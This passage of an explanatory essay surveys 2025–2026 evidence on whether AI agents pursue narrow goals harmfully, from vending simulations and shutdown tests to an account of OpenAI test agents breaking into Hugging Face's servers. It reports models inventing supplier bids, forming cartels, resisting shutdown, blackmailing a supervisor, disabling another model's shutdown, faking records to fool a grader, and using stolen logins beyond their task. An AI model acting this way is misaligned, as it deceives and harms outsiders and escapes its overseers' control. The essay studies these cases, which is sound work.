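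The tricks returned in June with Claude Fable 5. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, the model invented a lower quote from another distributor to get a better price. It also planned to become a competitor's wholesaler, so that the competitor would depend on it for stock and it could dictate his prices. Control over the competitor's supply was an instrumental goal that nobody had given it. In other business simulations that Andon Labs runs internally, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

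At the end of July, Andon Labs published a contest between Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that the three ran simulated vending machines on a busy San Francisco street and emailed each other under pseudonyms. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, against two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. TechFeed reports that Opus 5 abandoned a deal with Kimi K3 and did not disclose this for a week, while it and GPT-5.6 Sol undercut Kimi K3. Opus 5 also offered competitors bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* adds that it made up supplier bids and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. Opus 5 won with a record average balance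 of $11,182.

How far these results apply to a real shop is open to dispute. The models were more or less told to be ruthless, and Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* notes that they knew they were in a simulation. People who lie in the board game Diplomacy, where betrayal is expected, aren't necessarily liars at work. Anthropic had also just reported that, in its own tests, Opus 5 deceived less than other recent Claude models. Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, replies that nobody has shown that models can tell a test from real work the way people can tell a game from real life.

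The vending results are good evidence of how some models behave when ordered to win, but much weaker evidence of what they would do without that order. The results are still worrying because real owners often want as much profit as possible and may tell a model so.

### Two quantities to keep in balance

Vending-Bench gives models a quantity to maximise. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, instead told models to keep things in balance, but some of them started maximising anyway.

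The experiment tested two small models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, on four tasks in runs of 100 steps. In one task, the model harvested food from a stock that regrew more slowly if little was left. In another, it had to hold a single quantity close to a target, as a body does with its temperature. A third task had two such quantities. In the fourth, the model collected two goods. Each extra unit of a good was worth less than the one before, so the model did best by collecting both.

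Both models handled the single quantity well, but not the pair. The table shows one run of GPT-4o mini in which the target for each quantity was 100. Random changes also moved both quantities up or down by a few points at each step.

| Step | Amount the model added to A | Amount the model added to B | A's distance from target | B's distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
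| 10 | 0 | 10 | −2 | 24 |
| 31 | 0 | 15 | 6 | 309 |
| 32 | 0 | 20 | 10 | 327 |
| 35 | 0 | 35 | 6 | 418 |
| 44 | 0 | 75 | 1 | 871 |
| 99 | 0 | 325 | −6 | 10,984 |

The model kept A near its target throughout but drove B to more than a hundred times the right level. These figures were available to it, and it had acted on them correctly at the start.

In the fourth task, Claude 3.5 Haiku began with a sensible mixture of the two goods. It then chose 7 of the first and 3 of the second, then 8 and 2, then 9 and 1. From the eleventh step to the end, it took 10 of the first good and none of the second. It finished with 1,076 of the first and 154 of the second, when an even split would have given it 615 of each. A reminder in the prompt to balance the goods improved results but did not stop the failures.

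Pihlakas and Kuriakose argue that the models weren't simply confused, because the failures resembled runaway optimisation and began long before the context window was full. They suggest that training may have taught the models that more is generally better, or may have added different scores together, so that a high score on one objective made up for neglecting another. Another possibility they raise is that a model begins to copy its own recent actions instead of following its instructions. Another version of the *BioBlue* abstract suggests only this last explanation, but leaves open why the failures appear only when there are several objectives.

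GPT-4o mini seems to have been copying the pattern of its past requests. It raised its request for B from 15 to 20, 25, 30 and 35, and a maximiser would have had no reason to go up in fives. If a factory overfilled a tank a hundredfold, the damage would be the same whether the agent was copying or maximising, but the remedies would differ. Clearing the agent's history might fix the problem if it was copying its past actions, but wouldn't stop a maximiser.

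These are also old, small models, and Pihlakas and Kuriakose published selected runs instead of overall failure rates. They leave open how models with more reinforcement learning would do. Unlike the gold maximiser, which would guard its goal, these models drift from theirs. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, by Arike, Donoway and colleagues, studies the same weakness in agents that gradually stray from their original objective.

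### Does reinforcement learning make models seek power?

Developers can train a language model to give answers people prefer, or reward it whenever an automatic check finds that it has solved a problem. Rewarding success, as OpenAI did with the boat, might teach a model to value whatever helps it succeed, including money, access and staying switched on.

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) introduces InstrumentalEval, a benchmark that tests language models for instrumental behaviour. It has 76 short scenarios in six categories. The model under test writes a reply to each, and a second model judges whether the reply shows instrumental behaviour. UK Government BEIS's *InstrumentalEval*, a public version of the test, gives results for OpenAI's GPT-4o from both its own run and the original code.

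| Category | Public version | Original code |
|---|---|---|
| Evading shutdown | 95% | 100% |
| Running copies of itself | 85% | 77% |
| Hiding unwanted behaviour | 55% | 45% |
| Appearing aligned for strategic reasons | 36% | 64% |
| Hacking computer systems | 10% | 0% |
| Deceptive behaviour | 0% | 9% |

The overall rate in the public version was 54%. GPT-4o is a chat model that learned largely from human preferences, so a model can evidently score high on this test without much reinforcement learning on tasks. The scores are also imprecise. The rate for appearing aligned differs by 27 percentage points between the two runs, but that category has only about eleven scenarios, so three changed verdicts would account for the difference.

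A bigger limitation is that the test measures only what a model writes. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026), which uses the same scenarios, counts a reply as instrumental (labelled "convergence" in the paper) if it proposes or endorses strategies such as avoiding shutdown. A model that describes an escape because the scenario seems to call for one gets the same mark as one that would try to escape.

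Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, used InstrumentalEval to follow one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through its training. The model is unusual because its developers released copies saved during training. It first learned to imitate example answers, then learned from preferences between answers, and was finally trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as those in maths and coding.

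After the imitation stage, 25.0% of its replies counted as instrumental. The rate rose to 38.2% after the preference stage and peaked at 46.1% early in reinforcement learning. It then fell to 11.8% in the finished model. Compared with the imitation stage, the finished model had stopped giving instrumental replies in 13 scenarios and started giving them in three. The rate for a larger model in the same family also fell overall, from 35.5% to 22.4%.

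This counts against the claim that reinforcement learning always makes a model more inclined to seek power. But the exact rates depend heavily on the judge. When a second judge marked the same replies, the two agreed on 69% on average, and on only 55% at the peak. The experiment also cut off each reply at 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words, and models of this type often reason for longer than that. If the later versions used more of those tokens for reasoning, unfinished replies could explain part of the fall.

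The kind of training also matters. A model trained on maths problems is rewarded little for gathering money or avoiding a shutdown, compared with one trained to run a business for a year. These results therefore can't simply be applied to models that practise long tasks with tools.

### Models that avoided a shutdown

In 2025 the research group Palisade Research reported that some models acted to avoid shutdown, rather than only writing about it. Jeremy Schlatter and his colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that they were about to be shut down. They counted a model as resisting if it managed to continue answering questions. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, calls this the most comprehensive study of the subject so far.

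Three of the most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the prompt told them to allow a shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and to zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when the prompt added that it should comply even if this stopped it from finishing its task, and to 2% when the prompt said that this instruction came before every other one.

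Researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that the models were unsure which of two orders to follow. The user had told them to finish the problems and also to accept a shutdown that would stop them from finishing. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports what happened when the researchers made it clearer to Gemini 2.5 Pro which order took priority, in 1,000 runs of each version.

| What the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Runs in which it complied at once |
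|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown until the notice arrived | 7% |
| A shutdown notice might come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Complying came before all its other instructions, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model would replace it | 100% |
| To shut down only after finishing the problems | 100% |

The clearer instructions also removed all resistance from o3 and another OpenAI model, o4-mini. The researchers counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, so the 7% in the first row looks worse than it is. A model that tried to submit its answers early would fail by this standard but not by Palisade's.

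When Gemini failed to comply despite a warning, its written reasoning always mentioned finishing the task or saving its work. In 89% of those failures, the reasoning also raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle. Google DeepMind concluded that the tests point to a risk of accidents from unclear instructions and provide little evidence about whether models want to survive.

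Palisade's researchers replied that they too thought the models were trying to finish the task, and that they had never claimed the models had a survival drive. But they disputed that clear wording solves the problem, because similar wording hadn't eliminated resistance in their own tests. Google DeepMind tried Palisade's clearer prompts and found that they worked less well than its own, which it took as more evidence that models are very sensitive to wording.

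The two groups' agreement matters more than their remaining dispute, because the gold maximiser has no survival drive either. It resists shutdown to get more gold, much as these models resisted shutdown to finish some maths problems. "Ambiguity" also seems too mild a word for the second row of the table. If a pupil were told to let anyone take her pen during a maths test and she hid it, few people would blame the wording of the instruction.

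But the models stopped resisting shutdown once somebody told them clearly that it took priority. The gold maximiser would understand that instruction equally well and ignore it. The models seem to treat instructions as important in themselves, which is a large difference from the thought experiment.

In the discussion below Google DeepMind's post, one commenter argued that only this weight restrains the models. Developers can forbid resistance to shutdown in a prompt, but they can't list every other harmful action that might help with a task. The commenter expected training on longer tasks to strengthen such reasoning. One of the researchers replied that resisting a shutdown because it would interrupt a particular task differs from a general tendency towards self-preservation. The commenter saw no real difference, because a model that thinks harder will notice that the same reasoning applies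 to many more tasks.

The commenter seems right that the reasoning is the same in both cases. Whether models will act on it more widely depends on how they weigh it against their instructions, and a test with maths problems can't settle that.

Thorstad accepts that some leading models resist shutdown in some situations, and that future ones probably will too. He denies that this makes resistance likely when a model's actions would lead to catastrophe. He notes that Palisade's tests used a single task, that nothing harmful was at stake, and that most of the resistance that remained after a clear instruction came from Grok 4. He also cites Google DeepMind's success with better-worded prompts. The last point is the least reassuring, because an operator may discover that a prompt was unclear only after the model has disobeyed it.

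Later evidence on ambiguity is mixed. *AI self preservation is probably due to instruction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that models always complied with shutdown in simple scenarios whose prompts contained no conflicting goals. It also describes Anthropic experiments that fit this explanation less well. In one, Claude 4 learned from invented emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. In some of these tests, models used blackmail when the only pressure was the threat of replacement, and explicit warnings in the prompt didn't reliably stop them.

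### Copying stories or pursuing a goal

A model may also resist shutdown because its training text includes many stories in which machines do. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) looked for evidence of this using influence functions, which estimate how adding a passage to the training text would change a model's output. They applied the method to a conversation in which an AI assistant declined to be shut down, saying that it enjoyed living and learning.

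For a model with 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), the most influential passage came from a science fiction novel, where the computer Hal tries to persuade a spaceship's crew to stay. The second was about a man close to death in a desert, and the third was about living with chronic illness. All three shared few words with the conversation but had a similar theme. For a much smaller model, with 810 million parameters, the influential passages only shared phrases with the conversation, including one about Anglican bishops in the American colonies.

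This was good early evidence that a plea for life can come from human writing and doesn't require a plan to survive. Influence was generally spread over many passages, so the model wasn't reciting a single story. However, the method only approximates the effect of a very small change in training, and Grosse and colleagues searched only part of the training text. They also analysed models that hadn't yet been trained to be assistants, and developers do most of their work on behaviour during that later training.

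A more recent result also looks like imitation. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (April 2026) described tests by researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz in which models protected each other. In 99.7% of trials, Google's Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of another model with which it had a friendly history. Dawn Song, one of the researchers, told Fortune that the prompts had not stressed the importance of completing a task.

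That weakens the explanation based on conflicting orders, but it doesn't make the models look more like gold maximisers. A gold maximiser would save another machine only if that machine would help it get gold. The models could have learned loyalty to a friend from human stories, where it is common. A model with access to real controls could still do as much harm by imitating Hal as by pursuing a goal of its own.

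Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, ran an experiment that helps to distinguish models that only imitate stories about rogue machines from models that pursue goals. Imitators should misbehave most in dramatic situations, while models with goals should misbehave mainly when it helps achieve them. The researchers gave ten models seven dull office jobs, such as keeping a cloud service within budget or preserving a training run that was about to be cut off to save money. Each job had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking credits from another team without the finance department's approval.

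The researchers also changed one condition at a time. In some versions, the prompt said that success was critical or added a threat to the agent's existence. In one version, the official procedure could not succeed, so the forbidden shortcut was the only way to finish. Two of the eight versions permitted the shortcut. The researchers ran every combination three times, for a total of 1,680 runs.

The models took the shortcut in 86 cases, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of these. Blocking the official procedure raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, while raising the stakes had no comparable effect. The models therefore took the shortcut more often when it was useful, which supports the view that they were trying to finish the job. If they had been acting out a drama, they would probably have taken it more often in the versions about their own existence.

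The overall rate of 5.1% is far below the figures of around 90% from Palisade's first tests. The jobs resemble real work more closely than a blackmail plot does, and the prompts don't nudge the model towards misconduct. Fortune also reports that a Google DeepMind team found almost no scheming for self-preservation once it removed language stressing the importance of the goal, and that businesses hardly ever use such language in their prompts. Even a 5.1% rate could produce a great many violations, though, if companies ran millions of agents.

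### Are language models maximisers?

Many people think the maximiser belongs to an older kind of AI. The agent in the boat race began with no knowledge and learned all its behaviour by chasing a score. A language model first learns to predict an enormous amount of human writing, which gives it a picture of what people value before anyone rewards it for completing a task. It can take on a goal because a user mentions it and drop the goal when the user says to stop, without needing a fixed ranking of all possible futures.

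Much of the evidence supports this view. GPT-4o mini did not keep to its objective for even a hundred simple steps. Gemini stopped resisting shutdown after a change of wording. The most ruthless vending agents had been prompted to maximise, so they might have behaved decently under a different prompt.

The usual reply is that this describes language models as they were a few years ago. Developers now also train them by reinforcement on long tasks with tools. An agent that gives up at the first obstacle earns less reward than one that finds a way round it, and one that runs out of money or is switched off earns no more reward. Such training might therefore produce habits that don't depend on the prompt.

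The experiments so far give this reply only limited support. OLMo-3 became less inclined to give instrumental answers by the end of its reinforcement learning, but it had trained on problems with checkable answers, not on running a business. In Vending-Bench, Opus 4.8 behaved better than the models before it, but Fable 5 then behaved worse. Opus 4.8's improvement suggests that more capable models don't always act more like maximisers. However, it also earned less, so a company under commercial pressure may be tempted to train its models to be ruthless again.

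Language models are poor examples of the gold maximiser because their goals compete with instructions and habits and can fade over time. They can still act like one for a while when a prompt tells them to raise a single number, as Opus 5 did for a simulated year. A better test would be to train the goal into a model instead of writing it in the prompt, then check whether the model still obeyed a clear order to shut down.

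## The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026: a narrow task pursued into the real world

The vending-machine agents cheated only simulated suppliers and rivals. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They were trying to pass a test, and nobody had told them to attack the company.

Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. One is a technical report by OpenAI. The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Two of the three are from METR and one is from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, and they spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They drew on the messages the agents sent each other and on about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and thought.

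### The task and its limits

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can attack software. Each agent gets a program with a known weakness and has to exploit that weakness to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. Under the instructions, agents could use only that weakness, and any other method would fail the task.

OpenAI ran the agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with no direct internet access and no permitted way to contact each other. The agents could download software packages through a shared internal service. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking so that it could measure the models' full capabilities. About 95% of the agents that took part in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

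Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 have never been solved by any model. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

### From a message board to a break-in

On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task noticed that other agents were using the same package service and left a request for help there. Others replied. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. They set up mailboxes, gave each other assignments and agreed on rules for vetoing risky plans. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched never joined in.

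| Date in July | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10 | An agent finds working Hugging Face logins exposed in a public dataset and shares them. |
| 11 | One agent gets a Hugging Face server to reveal internal files, and another runs its own commands there. Hundreds join in. |
| 12 | Agents gain administrator-level access to several groups of servers. A large share of the agents stop at the same moment, for reasons nobody has established. |
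| 13 | Hugging Face locks out the remaining agents. |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the break-in without knowing who was behind it. |
| 19 | An alarm leads OpenAI to agents attacking its own systems, and it starts to shut the tests down. |
| 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in and informs Hugging Face. |
| 21 | OpenAI publicly accepts that its models were responsible. |

About 700 agents took part in the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours beforehand, more than 90% joined the attack. The agents ran commands on 41 of the server processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets, collected more logins and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took over a machine that somebody had rented from the cloud company Modal, and used an account at another company to store files.

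Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf later said at the Slush conference in Helsinki that the agents had stolen no critical data, according to ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*. That depends on what counts as critical, since OpenAI's list of what they took includes private data and logins to Hugging Face's production systems. Wolf also said that commercial AI models had refused to help analyse the attack because their safeguards blocked anything about hacking methods. The company used an open model instead, which Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) identifies as GLM 5.2.

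Hugging Face had reported the break-in to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. In The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, says he strongly believes that OpenAI had no malicious intent. By 25 July, OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model. It has since expanded its use of automated monitors that read agents' reasoning during training and testing and alert staff to anything suspicious. OpenAI says these monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, although it made that estimate after it knew what to look for.

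### Fooling a grader that did not exist

Within hours of finding each other, the agents worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They could have submitted these flags and received full marks, but they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would check their records and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI ran no such check.

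The agents therefore spent days trying to fool a grader they wrongly believed existed. Some tried to replace the program they had to attack with an easier one. Others looked for ways to interfere with the grading or fake their own records. About 7% of the records the investigators examined contain faked entries, all of them small tests. The agents turned to Hugging Face because they hoped records of other ExploitGym runs would reveal how the grader worked.

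Wijk and colleagues judge that this mattered more to the agents than finding answers, partly because many were already sure that their tasks had no proper solution. OpenAI gives a different motive, writing that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". Fortune (2026) gave a similar explanation in July, before either report came out.

Of the 100 agents the investigators looked at from the busiest hour for new arrivals, 97 showed interest in the grader, and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. The grader was the main motive for about 60, and solutions or records for about 30. An AI system did this sorting, and nobody had time to check it in detail. The two motives overlap, because another agent's record might contain both a solution and clues about the grader. Still, the investigators' account fits the agents' behaviour better, because an agent seeking only the flag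 could have stopped on the first night.

Many agents also worked to help the group. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, because the results would help others. One agent had a very large budget left but had seen its flag, and it thought that having seen it would disqualify it. The others urged it to end its run early for an experiment, and it agreed, reasoning that its prospects were "maybe already near zero". OpenAI had trained the research model to collaborate, which may explain some of this.

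The counts of agents and messages are more certain than any of these conclusions about motive. Wijk and colleagues had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and they can't rule out that it misled them. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from their report, though the researchers say that, apart from the removals marked in the text, it took out nothing important to their conclusions.

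### Which steps of the genie argument held

The first step of the argument held in this case. The agents had a narrow goal, which was to get a pass mark on a test OpenAI was using to measure hacking skill, and they tried to reach it by specification gaming. They used the package service to organise a break-in, although OpenAI had expected them to use it for packages.

The agents also gathered access as a means to an end. Infosecurity Magazine's *You Are Not the Target of AI Agents* calls Hugging Face a shortcut, useful to the agents only because it might help with the test. In the sample of 100, 66 agents showed a broader interest in logins or shared infrastructure. Often they had no clear idea how the attack would help them and hoped to find something useful. This is close to Bostrom's argument about resources, except that the agents sought access rather than matter and energy.

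The attack harmed outsiders without any sign of malice. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's own account of it, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune. But the agents understood that they were going too far. One noted that "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Such an agent is more like the indifferent genie than the literal-minded one.

The comparison with the gold maximiser is weaker here, because the agents' scruples had a little influence on what they did. One agent refused to take part. Another kept using stolen logins but decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's servers. When an agent asked the group whether it could email a researcher to request access to a dataset, a second agent vetoed the idea as manipulative, and the first obeyed. These were exceptions, and a more typical agent acknowledged that the attack was outside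 its task and reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of the records found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

Each agent's goal was limited to passing one task, and doing more than that earned nothing extra. Even so, the agents kept working after they had their flags in order to make success more certain, much like the agent that keeps checking its single tonne of gold.

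Weighing an action's risk against its benefit can make such an agent stop, as it did in one case. The agent was more than 90% confident that the calculated flag would work. It had also prepared a trick that interfered with the grading, but it thought the trick could help in less than 5% of cases and might go wrong in more than 20%, so it deleted the trick minutes before submitting its answer.

The agents did not acquire lasting resources either. ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents* points out that they earned nothing, held no money and bought no computing power, and that somebody else was paying for every machine they used. The one partial exception came on 19 July, when most of these agents were gone. Agents running on a different OpenAI model found keys and code that the earlier ones had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access to the package service.

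People could also stop the agents. When Hugging Face cancelled the stolen logins, some agents assumed the service was down and waited for it to come back. OpenAI ended the remaining runs and does not report that any agent resisted. The agents that gave up their own runs to help others showed little sign of a survival drive.

But people can only stop an attack they have noticed, which is the danger Wiener saw in fast machines. The agents went from running commands on one server process to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. OpenAI had a working off switch, but it didn't connect its agents to the attack until a week after the attack had ended, too late for the switch to help.

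### A deleted database and a gym booking

Two smaller incidents of 2026 raise the same questions in more familiar settings. In the first, a coding agent deleted a company's database and its backups. The wording of the request is the least convincing explanation, since a programmer would have known without a written rule that the company couldn't have wanted this. The permissions were much of the problem. Companies keep backups so that one mistake can't destroy everything, and that protection disappears if whoever can delete the database can also delete the backups. The agent also showed poor judgement, because deleting data is hard to undo and asking first takes little time. Stricter permissions are the better remedy here, since they would also protect the company from a tired employee's mistakes.

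In the second, an AI assistant cancelled a stranger's gym booking. The wording of the request matters a little more here, because people who ask for a place in a full class rarely add that everyone else should keep theirs. The booking system was also at fault for letting one customer's assistant cancel another customer's place. But most of the blame belongs to the assistant's judgement, because nearly anyone who found such a flaw would know not to use it. The harm also fell on somebody who had never asked the assistant for anything. It may go uncorrected, because a user who gets into a full class may never find out why, or may be quite pleased, whereas a company that loses its database will quickly change its permissions.

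### Security failure or alignment failure?

Many people read the Hugging Face break-in as an ordinary failure of security and engineering. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* summarises an industry incident review that takes this view. The review recommends stronger isolation, logins with narrower permissions and closer monitoring, and warns that restrictions in a prompt can't reliably contain an agent.

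Much in OpenAI's own account supports this reading. Many agents had used the same login to the package service. Agents in training had been leaving each other messages there since May, and an internal team noticed some of this late that month. On 27 June, an alarm led staff to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using the service to communicate and to reach other systems. The staff on duty decided they didn't need to stop it. In early July the agents' activity crashed the service, and OpenAI found that somebody had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI fixed the flaw it knew about and restarted the tests on 7 July, the day before the new message board appeared. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as signals that the company missed or failed to act on.

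On this reading, the agents did what human intruders do with leaked logins and badly protected servers. Better security would have kept the incident inside OpenAI, and people would not have needed the idea of a wish-granting genie to explain it.

Better security would have stopped the attack, but its absence doesn't explain why the agents tried to get out. An explanation has to include what they had learned in training, which OpenAI's report describes in unusual detail. In two tasks, agents received their reward after using access they weren't meant to have. In one, an agent had to make a social media post display a particular time but was given no way to set it. It found that its browser had far more power over the machine than anyone intended, used this to take full control, and changed the time. In the other, an agent had to recreate a program it wasn't allowed to see, and it found a way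 to reach the hidden original and copied it.

OpenAI found that cheating and probing forbidden systems became more common during training that contributed to the research model. The research model resembles the boat at least in part, because its training had sometimes rewarded it for cheating.

OpenAI's public summary accepts that the agents' actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Its technical report also stresses how unusual the circumstances were, with impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. When OpenAI repeated the test with the software and instructions that its customers get, the models' tendency to attack outside systems fell by a factor of more than 100, which suggests that the behaviour depends heavily on the setting. But a hundredth of 700 agents is still seven, and in the break-in one agent found the logins and another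 was the first to run commands on Hugging Face's servers. Those two agents had far more help than seven would have had.

The two readings are compatible. Weak security explains how far the agents got, and their training helps to explain why they tried. The disagreement matters mainly for deciding what to do next. If the only problem is an insecure sandbox, developers can fix it. That helps much less with commercial agents, because customers want them to have internet access and real logins, as the coding agent and the gym assistant did. Those agents need better judgement as well as narrower permissions.

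OpenAI was not the only company with this trouble. SC Media also describes a test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 came across instructions mentioning a nonexistent software package. The model published a malicious package to a public library, and 15 real systems ran it in about an hour. That test also had weak boundaries, so it doesn't settle the dispute, but it makes the problem harder to blame on one company's carelessness.

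Developers would still need security barriers even if they improved the agents' judgement. OpenAI says it has fixed the vast majority of the ways to cheat that it has observed in training, but that some still get through. The agents in July also found previously unknown flaws in the package service, so developers can't rely on any single barrier.

There is still no independent evidence about the training. The Decoder reports that METR wants outside investigators to trace such behaviour to the training runs that may have encouraged it, and to check whether a developer's fixes address the cause. OpenAI's agreement with Wijk and colleagues covered neither question, so outsiders know only what OpenAI has disclosed about how these agents learned to behave this way.
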